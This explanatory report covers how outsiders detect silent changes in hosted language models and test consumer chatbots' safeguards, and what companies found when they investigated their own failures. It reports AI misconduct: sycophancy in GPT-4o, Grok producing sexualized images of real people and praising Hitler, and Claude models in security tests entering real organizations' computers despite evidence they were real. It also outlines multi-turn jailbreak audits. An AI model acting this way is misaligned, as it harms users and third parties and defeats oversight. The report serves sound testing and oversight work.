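Chauvin and colleagues compared each set of 24 hourly responses with the next 24. They counted a change only if *S* was both above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. An *S* of 1 means that a typical token has become about 2.7 times more or less likely. This strict rule should produce very few false alarms, but it will also miss small changes. In the laboratory, the method was much more sensitive and could often detect a single step of extra training. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for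 an earlier method that uses the generated text.

Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes in the endpoints they watched, 34 of them on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They consider this notable because users might expect such models to be more stable, but most of the endpoints served open-weight models.

| Provider | Endpoints | Total time watched (years) | Changes | Changes per endpoint per year |
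|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Azure and xAI | 18 | 4.4 | 3 | 0.7 |
| Seven others, hosting open-weight models | 152 | 31.5 | 34 | 1.1 |

The seven hosts in the last row account for 74% of the time watched, so they would have had about 27 of the 37 changes if every endpoint changed equally often. They had 34, which suggests that their endpoints changed more often, though the comparison rests on only three changes in the other group. One plausible reason is that a company hosting someone else's model chooses its own compression and serving software. Nebius, one of the hosts, told the researchers that it makes changes regularly but could not share details. Lambda also declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

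Finding no changes in OpenAI's endpoints is mildly reassuring about its snapshots. By the rule of three, though, that result is still compatible with up to 3/6.9, or about 0.43, changes per endpoint per year, which is roughly one every two years. The true limit is probably higher, because one company's endpoints are likely to change together, so the 19 endpoints aren't independent tests.

The need for log-probabilities also limits which models the method can monitor. Chauvin and colleagues got them from only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers. The study's ten providers did not include Anthropic or Google. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers have to leave out log-probabilities and temperature whenever a GPT-6 model reasons before it answers, and GPT-6 Astra always does. The 37 changes are good evidence that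 hosted models change without notice, but they provide little evidence about the most capable commercial models and none about consumer apps.

### Prompts with two tied answers

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) describes a second method, which needs only the generated text. It relies on finding border inputs, prompts for which the two most likely next tokens are almost exactly tied. At a temperature of 0, an ordinary prompt gives the same first token nearly every time, but a border input sometimes gives one of the two tokens and sometimes the other. A tiny change in the model can break the tie, and then only one of them appears.

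The earlier formula for two tokens shows why this works best at low temperatures. If *p* is the first token's probability and an update changes the gap between the two scores by a small amount Δ*d*, the strength of the signal in each answer, relative to the random noise, is

*p*(1 − *p*) (Δ*d*)² / *T*².

With an exact tie, *p*(1 − *p*) stays at 1/4 at every temperature, so the signal grows without limit as *T* approaches 0. With any nonzero gap, *p*(1 − *p*) shrinks much faster than *T*², and the signal disappears. Chauvin and colleagues prove a version of this result for any number of tokens.

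Suppose an update widens the gap by 0.05. If the two tokens start tied, the first token's probability rises from 50% to 51.2% at a temperature of 1, to 62% at 0.1 and to 99.3% at 0.01. By the earlier formula for comparing two rates, a tester needs about 25,000 answers from each version to detect the change at a temperature of 1, about 250 at 0.1 and fewer than ten at 0.01. If the gap starts at 1 instead of 0, she needs about 1.8 million answers from each version at a temperature of 0.1.

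Exact ties are common enough to find by trial and error, even though scores can take so many values that ties should almost never occur. This is probably because computers round the scores and because batching changes which of two nearly tied scores is higher. The noise that makes a failure hard to reproduce at temperature 0 therefore helps to reveal changes in the model. Chauvin and colleagues sent short random prompts three times each and kept those that gave more than one answer, which are called border inputs. They found at least one on 78% of 131 endpoints. Testers have to find new border inputs for each model, because a prompt that produces a tie in one model is hardly any more likely than other prompts to produce a tie in another.

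Once the tester has a few border inputs, each check takes 15 one-token answers, three for each of five prompts. In tests on deliberately altered models, the method gave an altered model a higher score than an unaltered one about 90% of the time. Hourly checks would have cost about $2.20 a year at the price of GPT-4.1. The best earlier method that used only text reached 88% and would have cost $67 a year. Tracking log-probabilities costs even less than either method where the API returns them.

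Chauvin and colleagues then watched 53 live endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog explains one of them. On 29 January 2026, the company began sending requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a newer one with 14 billion, so developers who used the old name got a different model. Two other changes may also have been model replacements. The eight changes amount to about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the average in the earlier study. The two studies covered different endpoints and used different rules, so the higher rate doesn't show that changes are becoming more common.

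Border inputs don't work well on models that fix the temperature, such as GPT-6 Astra, or that hide the reasoning before their answers. A tester could compare longer texts instead. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) had five older OpenAI models write thousands of fictional reviews and news items, and could tell the models apart by features such as vocabulary and emotional tone. A small update to one model would probably be harder to detect than the differences between those five.

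### What an alarm leaves open

Neither method identifies what changed. New weights, stronger compression and different chips can all shift the probabilities. In one of the 37 cases, only the text attached to the tokens changed, not the probabilities, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer, the program that converts between text and tokens.

An alarm also doesn't show whether safety got better or worse. Compressing a model, for example, can sharply reduce refusals or hardly affect them. To find out, a tester has to run the same harmful and harmless requests on both versions. The old version may no longer be available when the alarm goes off, so she needs to have tested it beforehand. For rare failures, that means thousands of runs in advance and thousands more after the alarm, which costs far more than the monitoring.

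Both methods would miss some of the changes that matter most for safety. The letter "x" is not a sensitive message, so it should not have caused ChatGPT's safety router to switch to another model. A filter would not block it either, at a threshold of 0.60 or 0.70. A provider could replace its entire biology filter, and both methods would still show a stable endpoint.

A tester could in principle monitor a filter in a similar way, by sending a few requests every day that score close to its threshold. These would be the first to switch between passing and being blocked when the provider moved the threshold or retrained the filter. But a provider that counts flagged requests might restrict her account before it changed the filter.

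## Outside tests of consumer chatbots

Journalists, campaign groups and academics get around some of these limits by testing the consumer products. They open accounts, type requests that the chatbot should refuse, and count how often it answers. The companies often reply that the testers used the wrong version of the product or that the results are out of date, and outsiders usually can't tell whether the companies are right.

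### Grok's image editing

On 14 January 2026, Elon Musk's social network X announced limits on Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI, after users made it produce sexualized pictures of real women and children. Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, quotes two of the new rules. The Grok account, which answers people in public posts on X, would no longer edit photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing. X would also stop all users from generating such images "via the Grok account and in Grok in X", but only where they are illegal. X didn't list those places, and neither rule mentioned Grok's separate website and app.

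The Associated Press tried the tool the next morning. Kurtenbach (2026), in *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*, reported that free users could still edit images with a button on X and on the separate website and app, although the company had said that only paying subscribers could now create or edit images. The limit may never have covered the button, may not yet have reached everyone, or may not have worked. A free account based in California could also still make pictures of people in bikinis. That result is hard to interpret too, because nobody outside the company knew whether its block was meant to cover California.

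The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* describes a larger test by nine Reuters reporters in the US and the UK. They uploaded fully clothed photos of themselves and one another, told Grok that the person had not agreed, and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. Grok produced sexualized images in 45 of 55 tries between 14 and 16 January, and in 29 of 43 on 27 and 28 January. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused all the identical or nearly identical requests they received. The article doesn't separate the American results from the British ones. Comparing them would have been the most direct check on a location-based block.

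The reporters often could not tell why a request had failed. Grok produced no sexualized image in 24 of the 98 tries, but it called the request inappropriate in only seven cases. In others, it gave no response, returned a generic error message, or made pictures of different people who seemed to be AI-generated. A filter could have caused any of these results, but an overloaded server can also produce an error message. If some of the failures were technical faults, Grok's safeguards stopped fewer than 24 requests.

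The success rate fell from 82% to 67% between the two batches, so Grok may have become stricter. The usual test for a difference between two rates is

*z* = (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*<sub>1</sub> + 1/*n*<sub>2</sub>)],

where *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the two rates, *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> are the numbers of tries, and *p* is the rate for both batches together (74 of 98). This gives a *z* of about 1.6 and a *p*-value of about 0.10. If nothing had changed, a difference at least this large would still turn up about one time in ten. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of 32 percentage points to a rise of 3, and reliably detecting a fall of the observed size would take about 140 tries per batch.

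This calculation treats the 98 tries as independent, but at least one reporter followed a successful request with more extreme ones about the same person, and each reporter probably made all their tries from one account and country. If each reporter made an equal share of the tries, and one reporter's results within a batch had a correlation of 0.2, *z* would drop to about 1.2 and the *p*-value would rise to about 0.23. The calculation also assumes that the two batches contained the same mix of requests and countries. If more of the second batch came from the UK, for example, the rate could have fallen without any change to Grok. The first batch also began on the day of the announcement, so it may mix results from before and after the new limits.

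X and xAI did not answer when Reuters asked what they had changed between the batches, though xAI repeatedly replied "Legacy Media Lies". The test is good evidence that Grok still produced these images easily two weeks after the announcement, but it can't show whether Grok had become any safer in the meantime.

### The same request from different countries

Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, directly compared models' answers across countries. They collected more than 700,000 answers from 15 models to statements in 13 languages about politics, religion, sex, hate and other sensitive subjects. For the eight models they reached through companies' APIs, they sent the statements from up to 12 countries using a VPN, which makes internet traffic appear to come from somewhere else. They counted an answer as moderated if the model refused or if the answer was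 evasive, incomplete or full of disclaimers.

In the main example, Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated its answers to statements about German politics 74% more often for requests from India than for requests from Brazil, and 45% more often than for requests from Germany. These differences are relative, so if the rate for Brazil were 10%, the rate for India would be about 17% and the rate for Germany 12%.

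This is suggestive evidence that location matters, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The study allows thousands of comparisons between models, subjects and countries, so some large differences would appear by chance. The researchers also sent each request only once, so only averages over many statements are informative. They found the most moderation from Russia, where they could reach only DeepSeek, Claude and Grok. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the highest moderation rate, and GPT-4.1, which was unavailable in Russia, had the lowest. The high Russian figure may therefore partly reflect which models people can use there.

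The language of a request has its own effect on the answer. Across the study, models gave evasive or otherwise limited answers to 24.9% of requests in Zulu and 14.3% of those in German. An engineer who translates a complaint into English before testing it may get a different result, even if she gets the country right.

A VPN changes only the network address, but a consumer app can also use the country in the account settings, the app store or the phone number to locate a user. X did not say which of these its block relied on. A tester in London who connects through California may get the British version, the Californian version or a mixture of the two.

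### ChatGPT through the API and in the app

In August 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, published an outside test of ChatGPT that repeated its prompts more than most such tests do. According to its report, *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?*, CCDH researchers opened three ChatGPT accounts as imaginary American 13-year-olds and gave each 20 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders or drugs and alcohol. They then sent every prompt through the API 20 times and judged 53% of the 1,200 answers harmful. Twenty repeats give a fair idea of how often each prompt produces a harmful answer, but the API doesn't involve a teenager's account. The researchers held each conversation only once in the app, which is closer to what a child would experience.

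The group later compared GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o. The technology site Futurism reported that GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 63 of 120 prompts and GPT-4o to 52. CCDH's chief executive called GPT-5 an "upgrade" that did more potential harm. If the answers were independent, a gap that large would arise by chance about 16% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that GPT-5 was worse. It is much stronger evidence that both models often gave harmful answers to these prompts.

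OpenAI told the Guardian that the study "does not reflect the latest improvements made to ChatGPT in early October". It listed an updated GPT-5 model, automatic routing to safer models and parental controls. It also objected that CCDH had used the API instead of the chatbot. That objection is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the chatbot would have refused more of the 120 prompts.

That same month, *Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) compared the app and the API directly. One researcher in California put 100 sensitive statements to Gemini and ChatGPT within a single week, once in each web app and once through each API. Two of the authors then judged together which answer in each pair was more restrictive, and so did two language models.

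| Who judged the 100 pairs | Gemini: app stricter | Gemini: API stricter | ChatGPT: app stricter | ChatGPT: API stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |

The paper concludes that the apps are consistently stricter. All three rows show stricter apps, but the size of the difference depends almost entirely on the grader. The researchers found the app stricter in nine pairs and the API stricter in five, a split that chance could easily produce. Claude Haiku's verdicts matched the researchers' on only 14% of the ChatGPT pairs. The study is therefore weak evidence that ChatGPT's app was much safer than the API, at least for single messages from an adult's account. It didn't test long conversations or teenagers' accounts, where OpenAI's extra safeguards should matter most.

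Copying an app's settings to the API may not make the API behave like the app. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, compared the two for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini between March and May 2026. They used three to five paid accounts per company, turned memory off, and sent each question five times to the app and the API, within seconds of each other. The tests covered general knowledge, social bias and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), but not refusals. On average the API scored 3.4 percentage points higher. For the five systems whose system prompts had circulated online, adding those prompts to the API reduced the average gap, regardless of which scored higher, only from 6.5 points to 6.4. Changing the temperature didn't help either.

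The largest gap between the API and the app was in sycophancy. Each test item described a personal conflict in two versions that reversed who was in the wrong, and a model failed if it sided with the writer both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 72.6% of these items through the API and only 44.2% in the app. Wang and colleagues could not confirm that the app and the API used exactly the same model, so a difference in models may explain part of the gap. They found no significant differences between accounts, but a test with five accounts could easily miss an experiment that covers few users.

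Other studies also found gaps between models' behavior in the API and in consumer apps, but not always in the same direction. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) found that three of four models were more sycophantic in the app. On one measure, DeepSeek was less sycophantic in the app, at 43.0% compared with 82.3% through the API. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) scored how far models endorsed a pseudo-scientific claim. GPT-4.1 endorsed it more through the API (34.7 against 12.6), while Gemini 3 Pro endorsed it more on the web (35.7 against 15.0). A gap can also appear in one round of testing and not another. Grok 4.1 Fast scored about the same both ways in November 2025, but in another round it scored a steady 75 through the API and averaged 5.5 on the web.

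### The Canadian audit

The most direct comparison of apps and APIs on harmful requests is *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026), from McGill University in Montreal. It tested four companies' chatbots in English and French in May and June 2026. An AI model played a determined user who started with a harmless subject and worked toward a harmful request over up to 20 turns. Another model scored every answer for refusal, convincingness and specificity. An attack succeeded if the chatbot gave a convincing and specific harmful answer, which happened in 145 of 420 runs (35%).

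| Product | Successful attacks out of 60 |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, API | 37 |
| ChatGPT, app | 23 |
| Gemini, API | 37 |
| Gemini, app | 40 |
| Claude, API | 1 |
| Claude, app | 4 |
| Meta AI, app | 3 |

ChatGPT's app resisted more of the attacks than its API did, which is consistent with OpenAI's reply to CCDH. If the runs were independent, a gap this large would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. But the app also used different models. On the researchers' free account, it used GPT-5.3-mini 93% of the time and GPT-5.5 the rest, while their API tests used GPT-5.3-chat. The difference could come from the app's safeguards, the models or both. The cause matters little to users of the free app, but an engineer debugging the system would need to know it. Gemini's app showed no sign of extra protection.

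Meta AI had a low total, but its filter blocked 87% of the runs, often at the harmless opening message, and could lock the account for 24 hours. The table leaves out this drawback. Steel and colleagues did not count wrongly blocked requests, so a chatbot that refused everything would have had a perfect score.

The researchers also measured how often a repeated attack gave a different result by running each combination of product, language and target three times. In 27% of the combinations, the three runs did not all end the same way, so two runs of the same attack disagreed about 18% of the time. Results were split in 50% of the combinations for Gemini and 35% for ChatGPT, but only 5% for Claude Haiku and 10% for Meta AI, which both nearly always resisted. Some of this variation came from the attacking model, which wrote new messages each time. To isolate the chatbot's share, the researchers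 would have had to send exactly the same messages again.

Only about 58% of the attempted attacks produced valid runs. The researchers discarded the rest, mostly because the attacking model used the wrong language or gave away that it was running a test. They also reused accounts, and some products did not let them turn memory off, so one run could have influenced the next. They searched the transcripts for references to earlier chats and found none, but memory can affect an answer without the chatbot mentioning it.

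### When a company has already updated its product

In November and December 2025, CNN and CCDH tested whether ten chatbots would help someone plan a violent attack. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, the researchers posed as 13-year-old boys and used 18 scenarios. Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* adds that they used accounts in the US and the EU and tried each combination twice, for a total of 720 answers. In each conversation, they sent two messages suggesting that the user might be violent and two requesting practical help.

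The chatbots gave US accounts helpful answers 76% of the time and refused 20% of the time. Perplexity helped in every case and Meta AI in 97%, according to the security association ASIS, while Claude refused 49 of 72 requests. Two tries are enough to reveal a chatbot that helps almost every time, but they would often miss a rarer failure. The comparison may also be uneven. Anthropic requires Claude's users to confirm that they are adults, so the Claude account was probably not registered with a teenager's age.

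When CCDH published the results in 2026, Meta and Microsoft told reporters that they had made fixes, and Google and OpenAI said that they had newer models. These replies may well be true, as companies update their chatbots every few weeks, but they don't contradict the test, which covered how the chatbots behaved in late 2025. An outsider would have to run the test again to check whether the updates had solved the problem, and even a better result wouldn't show which change was responsible.

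Later tests give some indirect evidence on Meta's reply. Meta AI helped in 97% of CNN and CCDH's cases, but only 5% of the Canadian attacks on it succeeded about six months later. The two tests used different requests and scoring, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. Still, the large drop and the frequent blocking suggest that Meta had made its chatbot much stricter. It may now be too strict, since the filter often stopped harmless messages.

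Independent tests also provide some support for OpenAI's claim about October 2025. Kirgis and colleagues compared their early October tests of the API model "gpt-5-chat-latest" with another project's results from mid-August, using the same 14 opening messages and the same AI grader. In August the model showed about ten times as much bad behavior (such as reinforcing delusions) as good behavior (such as suggesting outside help). In October the proportions were roughly reversed. This fits OpenAI's statement that it had improved GPT-5. Because the improvement also appeared in the API, it can't have come only from safeguards in the app.

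A newer model isn't necessarily safer, however. Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash while the Canadian audit was under way, so Steel and colleagues ran the same API attacks on both the old and new models. The overall success rate went from 58% to 62%, a difference well within chance. But successful attacks involving self-harm fell from 10 of 12 to 4 of 12, while those involving the bullying of children rose from 1 of 6 to 6 of 6. The new model was also much easier to attack in English than in French (77% against 47%), whereas the old model had shown hardly any difference. The groups are small, so chance may explain some of these changes. Even so, a company could truthfully say that its new model was better on self-harm even if it had become worse on something else.

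Testers can partly address the objection that a result is out of date by repeating the same test on a schedule. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) does this with OpenAI's moderation tools and models. It feeds them Wikipedia articles on social issues, records the version of each article, and publishes the share flagged on each date. The project switched from GPT-4.1 to the newly released GPT-5 in August 2025, so a jump in the figures that month could come from the switch alone. It also requests OpenAI's moderation model by the alias "omni-moderation-latest", so an update to that model could also cause a jump.

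Repeating a test can be inexpensive. The Canadian audit cost about $42 in API fees, not counting staff time or the researchers' own hardware. Deciding what to do with the prompts is harder. A company needs the exact wording to reproduce a failure, but it could also use that wording to block those particular messages without fixing the underlying fault. The product would then look fixed when testers ran the same prompts again. Testers could give the company half of their prompts and keep the other half for the next round. If the company has fixed the fault itself, the failure rate should fall about as much on the withheld prompts as on the shared ones.

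## What companies found when they investigated their own failures

An outside tester can show that a product has changed, but usually only the company can find out why, because it has the code, the release dates and the logs. A few companies have published investigations of their own failures. Like medical case reports, these can explain one failure in detail but can't show how common such failures are. The companies also choose which cases to publish, and they write the accounts themselves.

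### Three changes to Claude Code

In March 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, began complaining that its work had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traced the complaints to three separate changes.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium because some users had been waiting so long that the program seemed frozen. On 26 March it shipped a change meant to make resuming a session after an idle hour cheaper and faster, but the code had a bug. On 16 April it added an instruction to the system prompt that limited most final answers to 100 words and the text between tool uses to 25.

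| Dates in 2026 | Lower default effort | Bug after an idle hour | Word limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 25 March | Yes | No | No |
| 26 March to 6 April | Yes | Yes | No |
| 7 to 9 April | No | Yes | No |
| 10 to 15 April | No | No | No |
| 16 to 19 April | No | No | Yes |

Not every user had all of these problems. The lower default did not affect users who had set the effort to high themselves, and the bug did not affect those who never left a session idle. Together, the changes looked like one vague decline that came and went. Someone who complained on 5 April and tried again on 12 April would have found nothing wrong, and on 17 April might have mistaken a new problem for the old one. Anthropic started investigating the reports in early March but at first could not tell them apart from the normal variation in user feedback. Neither its tests nor its staff's use of the product reproduced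 the problems.

The bug was the hardest of the three to find. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation history so that the model can see on later turns why it made an edit. After an idle hour, the server's cache no longer holds that history, so the server has to process it all again. Anthropic meant to shorten the history by deleting the old reasoning once, when the user came back, but the software kept deleting it on every turn for the rest of the session, leaving only the latest block. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, the software deleted even the reasoning behind the current step. Claude kept working but became forgetful and repetitive. The deletions also stopped the cache from working, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner.

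This bug appears only when a session sits idle for more than an hour and then continues for several turns, so a tester can't reproduce it by entering the user's prompt in a new session. Two unrelated experiments made it even harder to reproduce. One was a trial of message queuing on Anthropic's servers that only staff received. The other changed how Claude Code displays reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the public version. Human and automated code reviews also missed it, as did several kinds of automated test. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

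The word limits had passed several weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt to see what each one did, a method called ablation, and used a wider set of tests. One of them showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Small drops are easy to miss. If this one was a fall from 70% to 67% of tasks solved, the earlier formula for comparing two rates would require about 3,800 tries per version. (Giving both versions the same tasks would reduce that number.)

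These faults affected quality rather than safety, and Anthropic did not report that they led to harmful answers. The case still matters for safety because the system prompt and the conversation history also affect whether a model refuses. In Chen's experiments, agents broke rules that had dropped out of their history. A bug that deleted such a rule after an idle hour would also not show up in a fresh session, and users would probably complain about it less than they do about bad code.

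Anthropic said that more of its staff would use the exact public version of Claude Code, and that it would run a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changed the product's system prompt. It also promised longer trial periods and more gradual rollouts for changes that might make the model less capable. Gradual rollouts limit the damage from a bad change, but they also keep users on different versions for longer, which may make individual complaints harder to reproduce.

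Outsiders could check parts of this account. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 saved session files, which found that Claude had become more likely to start editing before researching the problem and that its reasoning had become shallower. The audit is good evidence that the complaints were real, but session files alone can't separate three overlapping causes. A Reddit user reported that instructions to be brief were still in the system prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them. However, the user quoted the phrase "short and concise", which is not the wording of the word limits, so the user and Anthropic may both be right. Outsiders can't check another commenter's suspicion that Anthropic shortened idle sessions mainly to save money.

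### Three versions of GPT-4o in five days

The name GPT-4o covered several versions of the product within a few days in April 2025. OpenAI began rolling out an update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday the company could see that the updated model was sycophantic, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

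A user who asked "GPT-4o" the same question on Wednesday, on Saturday and early on Monday would therefore have received answers from the old model, the new model, and the new model with a different system prompt. During the rollout and the rollback, two users could also get different models at the same time. OpenAI did not say whether it kept the new prompt after restoring the old model. If it did, that combination was a fourth version. An engineer who tested a complaint from Saturday on the following Wednesday would have been testing a different model under the same name.

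This failure was more relevant to safety than the one in Claude Code. The updated model validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage sycophancy.

OpenAI traced the sycophancy to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial, including ones involving user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change rewarded the model during training for answers like those users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and published no experiment that removed the changes one at a time.

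The update passed OpenAI's offline tests, which run on fixed sets of prompts before release, because none of the tests used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly measured whether the model would help malicious users. A small A/B test then showed that people liked the new model. But people often like agreement, so the A/B test had the same bias as the thumbs-up signal in training, and a larger one would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the other results were good.

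OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy to its launch process and said that behavior problems can now block a release. It also promised to announce even subtle updates. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected users to notice little difference, so those who did notice a change had no release date to check it against.

### Sixteen hours of old instructions in Grok

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI changed code that prepares the input for the Grok account on X. The change accidentally brought back old instructions. The next day Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The company noticed the problem that morning and disabled the account after the change had been live for 16 hours. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation.

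Like Anthropic, xAI looked for the cause by ablation. It blamed three lines in Grok's instructions, which told it to be "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply "just like a human". According to xAI, these lines made Grok go along with whatever was already in a thread, including hate speech. If so, an engineer trying to reproduce the failure would need the whole thread and the old instructions, not just a screenshot of one reply.

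xAI's explanation may be incomplete. On 9 July, before xAI published it, Elon Musk said that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts", which puts more of the blame on users. Engadget noted that some of the Nazi references were unprompted. The Decoder, in *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, called the explanation a flimsy excuse and argued that the real source was Musk's effort to build his own politics into the model. The revised prompt still told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it had good evidence for them.

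None of the three lines mentions Hitler or Jews, and many models would probably not praise Hitler if given them. Gupta and Tanwisuth's finding that the choice of model matters more than the system prompt also suggests that the underlying model contributed to the failure. An ablation can show that Grok behaves better without the lines, but not that the underlying model is sound. xAI's explanation, as Engadget quotes it, doesn't give failure rates with and without the lines, so outsiders can't tell how much difference the lines made.

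xAI removed the old code, reorganized the system and published the new system prompt. Publishing it helps outsiders less than it might seem to. The published text is what xAI intends to send to the model, and in July the fault was in code that sent something else. When xAI limited Grok's image editing six months later, outsiders again had trouble telling what had actually changed.

### A filter that was off for eleven months

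All three of those faults produced answers that users could see and complain about. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a different kind of fault in its *Risk Report*. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons blocked nothing from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges.

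The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging of whatever the filters flagged. An engineer who checked the log for dangerous requests would have found none, whether or not anyone had made any. Tests of the public Claude app would not have revealed the fault either, because it affected only the contractors' platforms.

Anthropic could still investigate because it had kept the raw transcripts. It used one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to check every message people sent in those eleven months, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them. Of the other 440, 378 came from red-teaming, in which people look for weaknesses by trying to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

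The small sample is a weakness because, by the rule of three, 30 harmless transcripts are compatible with misuse in up to about 10% of the red-teaming group. Anthropic acknowledged that a malicious person could probably have gotten red-teaming work through one of its vendors, and such a person's requests would have looked like ordinary work. Reading all 378 red-teaming transcripts would have taken little work compared with searching 133 million exchanges. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But it said the discovery makes other, similar problems more likely, and it raised its estimate of the risk in February from very low to low.

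A safeguard can also confuse users when it does act, if the company doesn't tell them. In *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the forum Hacker News, a user of OpenAI's Codex reported that the agent suddenly became slower and seemed different one afternoon in February. The user turned on detailed logging and found that GPT-5.2 was answering instead of GPT-5.3-Codex. The cause may have been a safeguard that switches Codex to GPT-5.2 for requests that look like hacking. According to a notice quoted in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, the company had not yet added alerts about that switch. But a participant in that thread suspected that OpenAI was also running A/B tests with different Codex models, which would look the same to a user. The user could tell from the log which model had answered, but not why.

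### How Anthropic changed its explanation

After OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached another company's systems, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in which Claude models entered the computers of real organizations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The incidents happened in tests without the usual safeguards, not in conversations with customers, but they are relevant here because Anthropic worked backward from saved transcripts and published two explanations six weeks apart.

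In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment (roughly, whether a model acts as its developers intend). The models had repeatedly written in their reasoning that the systems were simulated, and Anthropic largely accepted this. On 9 September, Anthropic changed its assessment, concluding that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. It also said that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote.

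The transcripts made this revision possible. Claude Mythos 5 was the model that worried Anthropic most. Anthropic showed separate copies of it each piece of evidence from the incident, without the earlier history. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, only about 1% of the model's actions were followed by a clear statement that the systems were real. The model could therefore recognize the evidence, but the accumulated history seems to have led it to the wrong conclusion.

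Anthropic also restarted models from saved points in the transcripts. In July it had noted with some optimism that its newest model stopped its attack on its own once it identified the target as real. When Anthropic reran that model from earlier points, the model continued the attack most of the time, so the original stop may have been luck.

The results are limited because another Claude model had to simulate the responses of outside systems in some of the reruns, and language models graded most of the outputs. Anthropic also searched its training data for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause.

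Anthropic's July search missed a group of transcripts, and the company noticed this only in August while collecting material for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. The missed transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. The first stage flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but four cases are too few to test a search well, because one that catches only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about one time in twenty.

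Anthropic has since increased its monitoring and set stricter requirements for the outside firms that run such tests. It also signed an agreement that lets METR investigate the incidents and gives it access to transcripts and employees.

### Which failures companies investigate

In every case, the company's routine checks missed the problem or failed to stop it, and the user's latest message alone would not have been enough to reproduce it. The model had changed only in the GPT-4o case. In Claude Code, Grok and the contractors' platforms, the fault was in a default setting, a prompt or the surrounding software, so someone testing the same model through an API would probably have found nothing wrong.

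Less visible faults seem to have lasted longer. Grok's posts were public, and xAI stopped them within a day. OpenAI needed about five days to replace the sycophantic model, the Claude Code bug lasted 15 days, and the filter fault lasted eleven months. Five or six cases can't establish a pattern, but a plausible explanation is that people complain when a chatbot insults them or ruins their code, while someone who wants forbidden help and gets it has no reason to report the failure.

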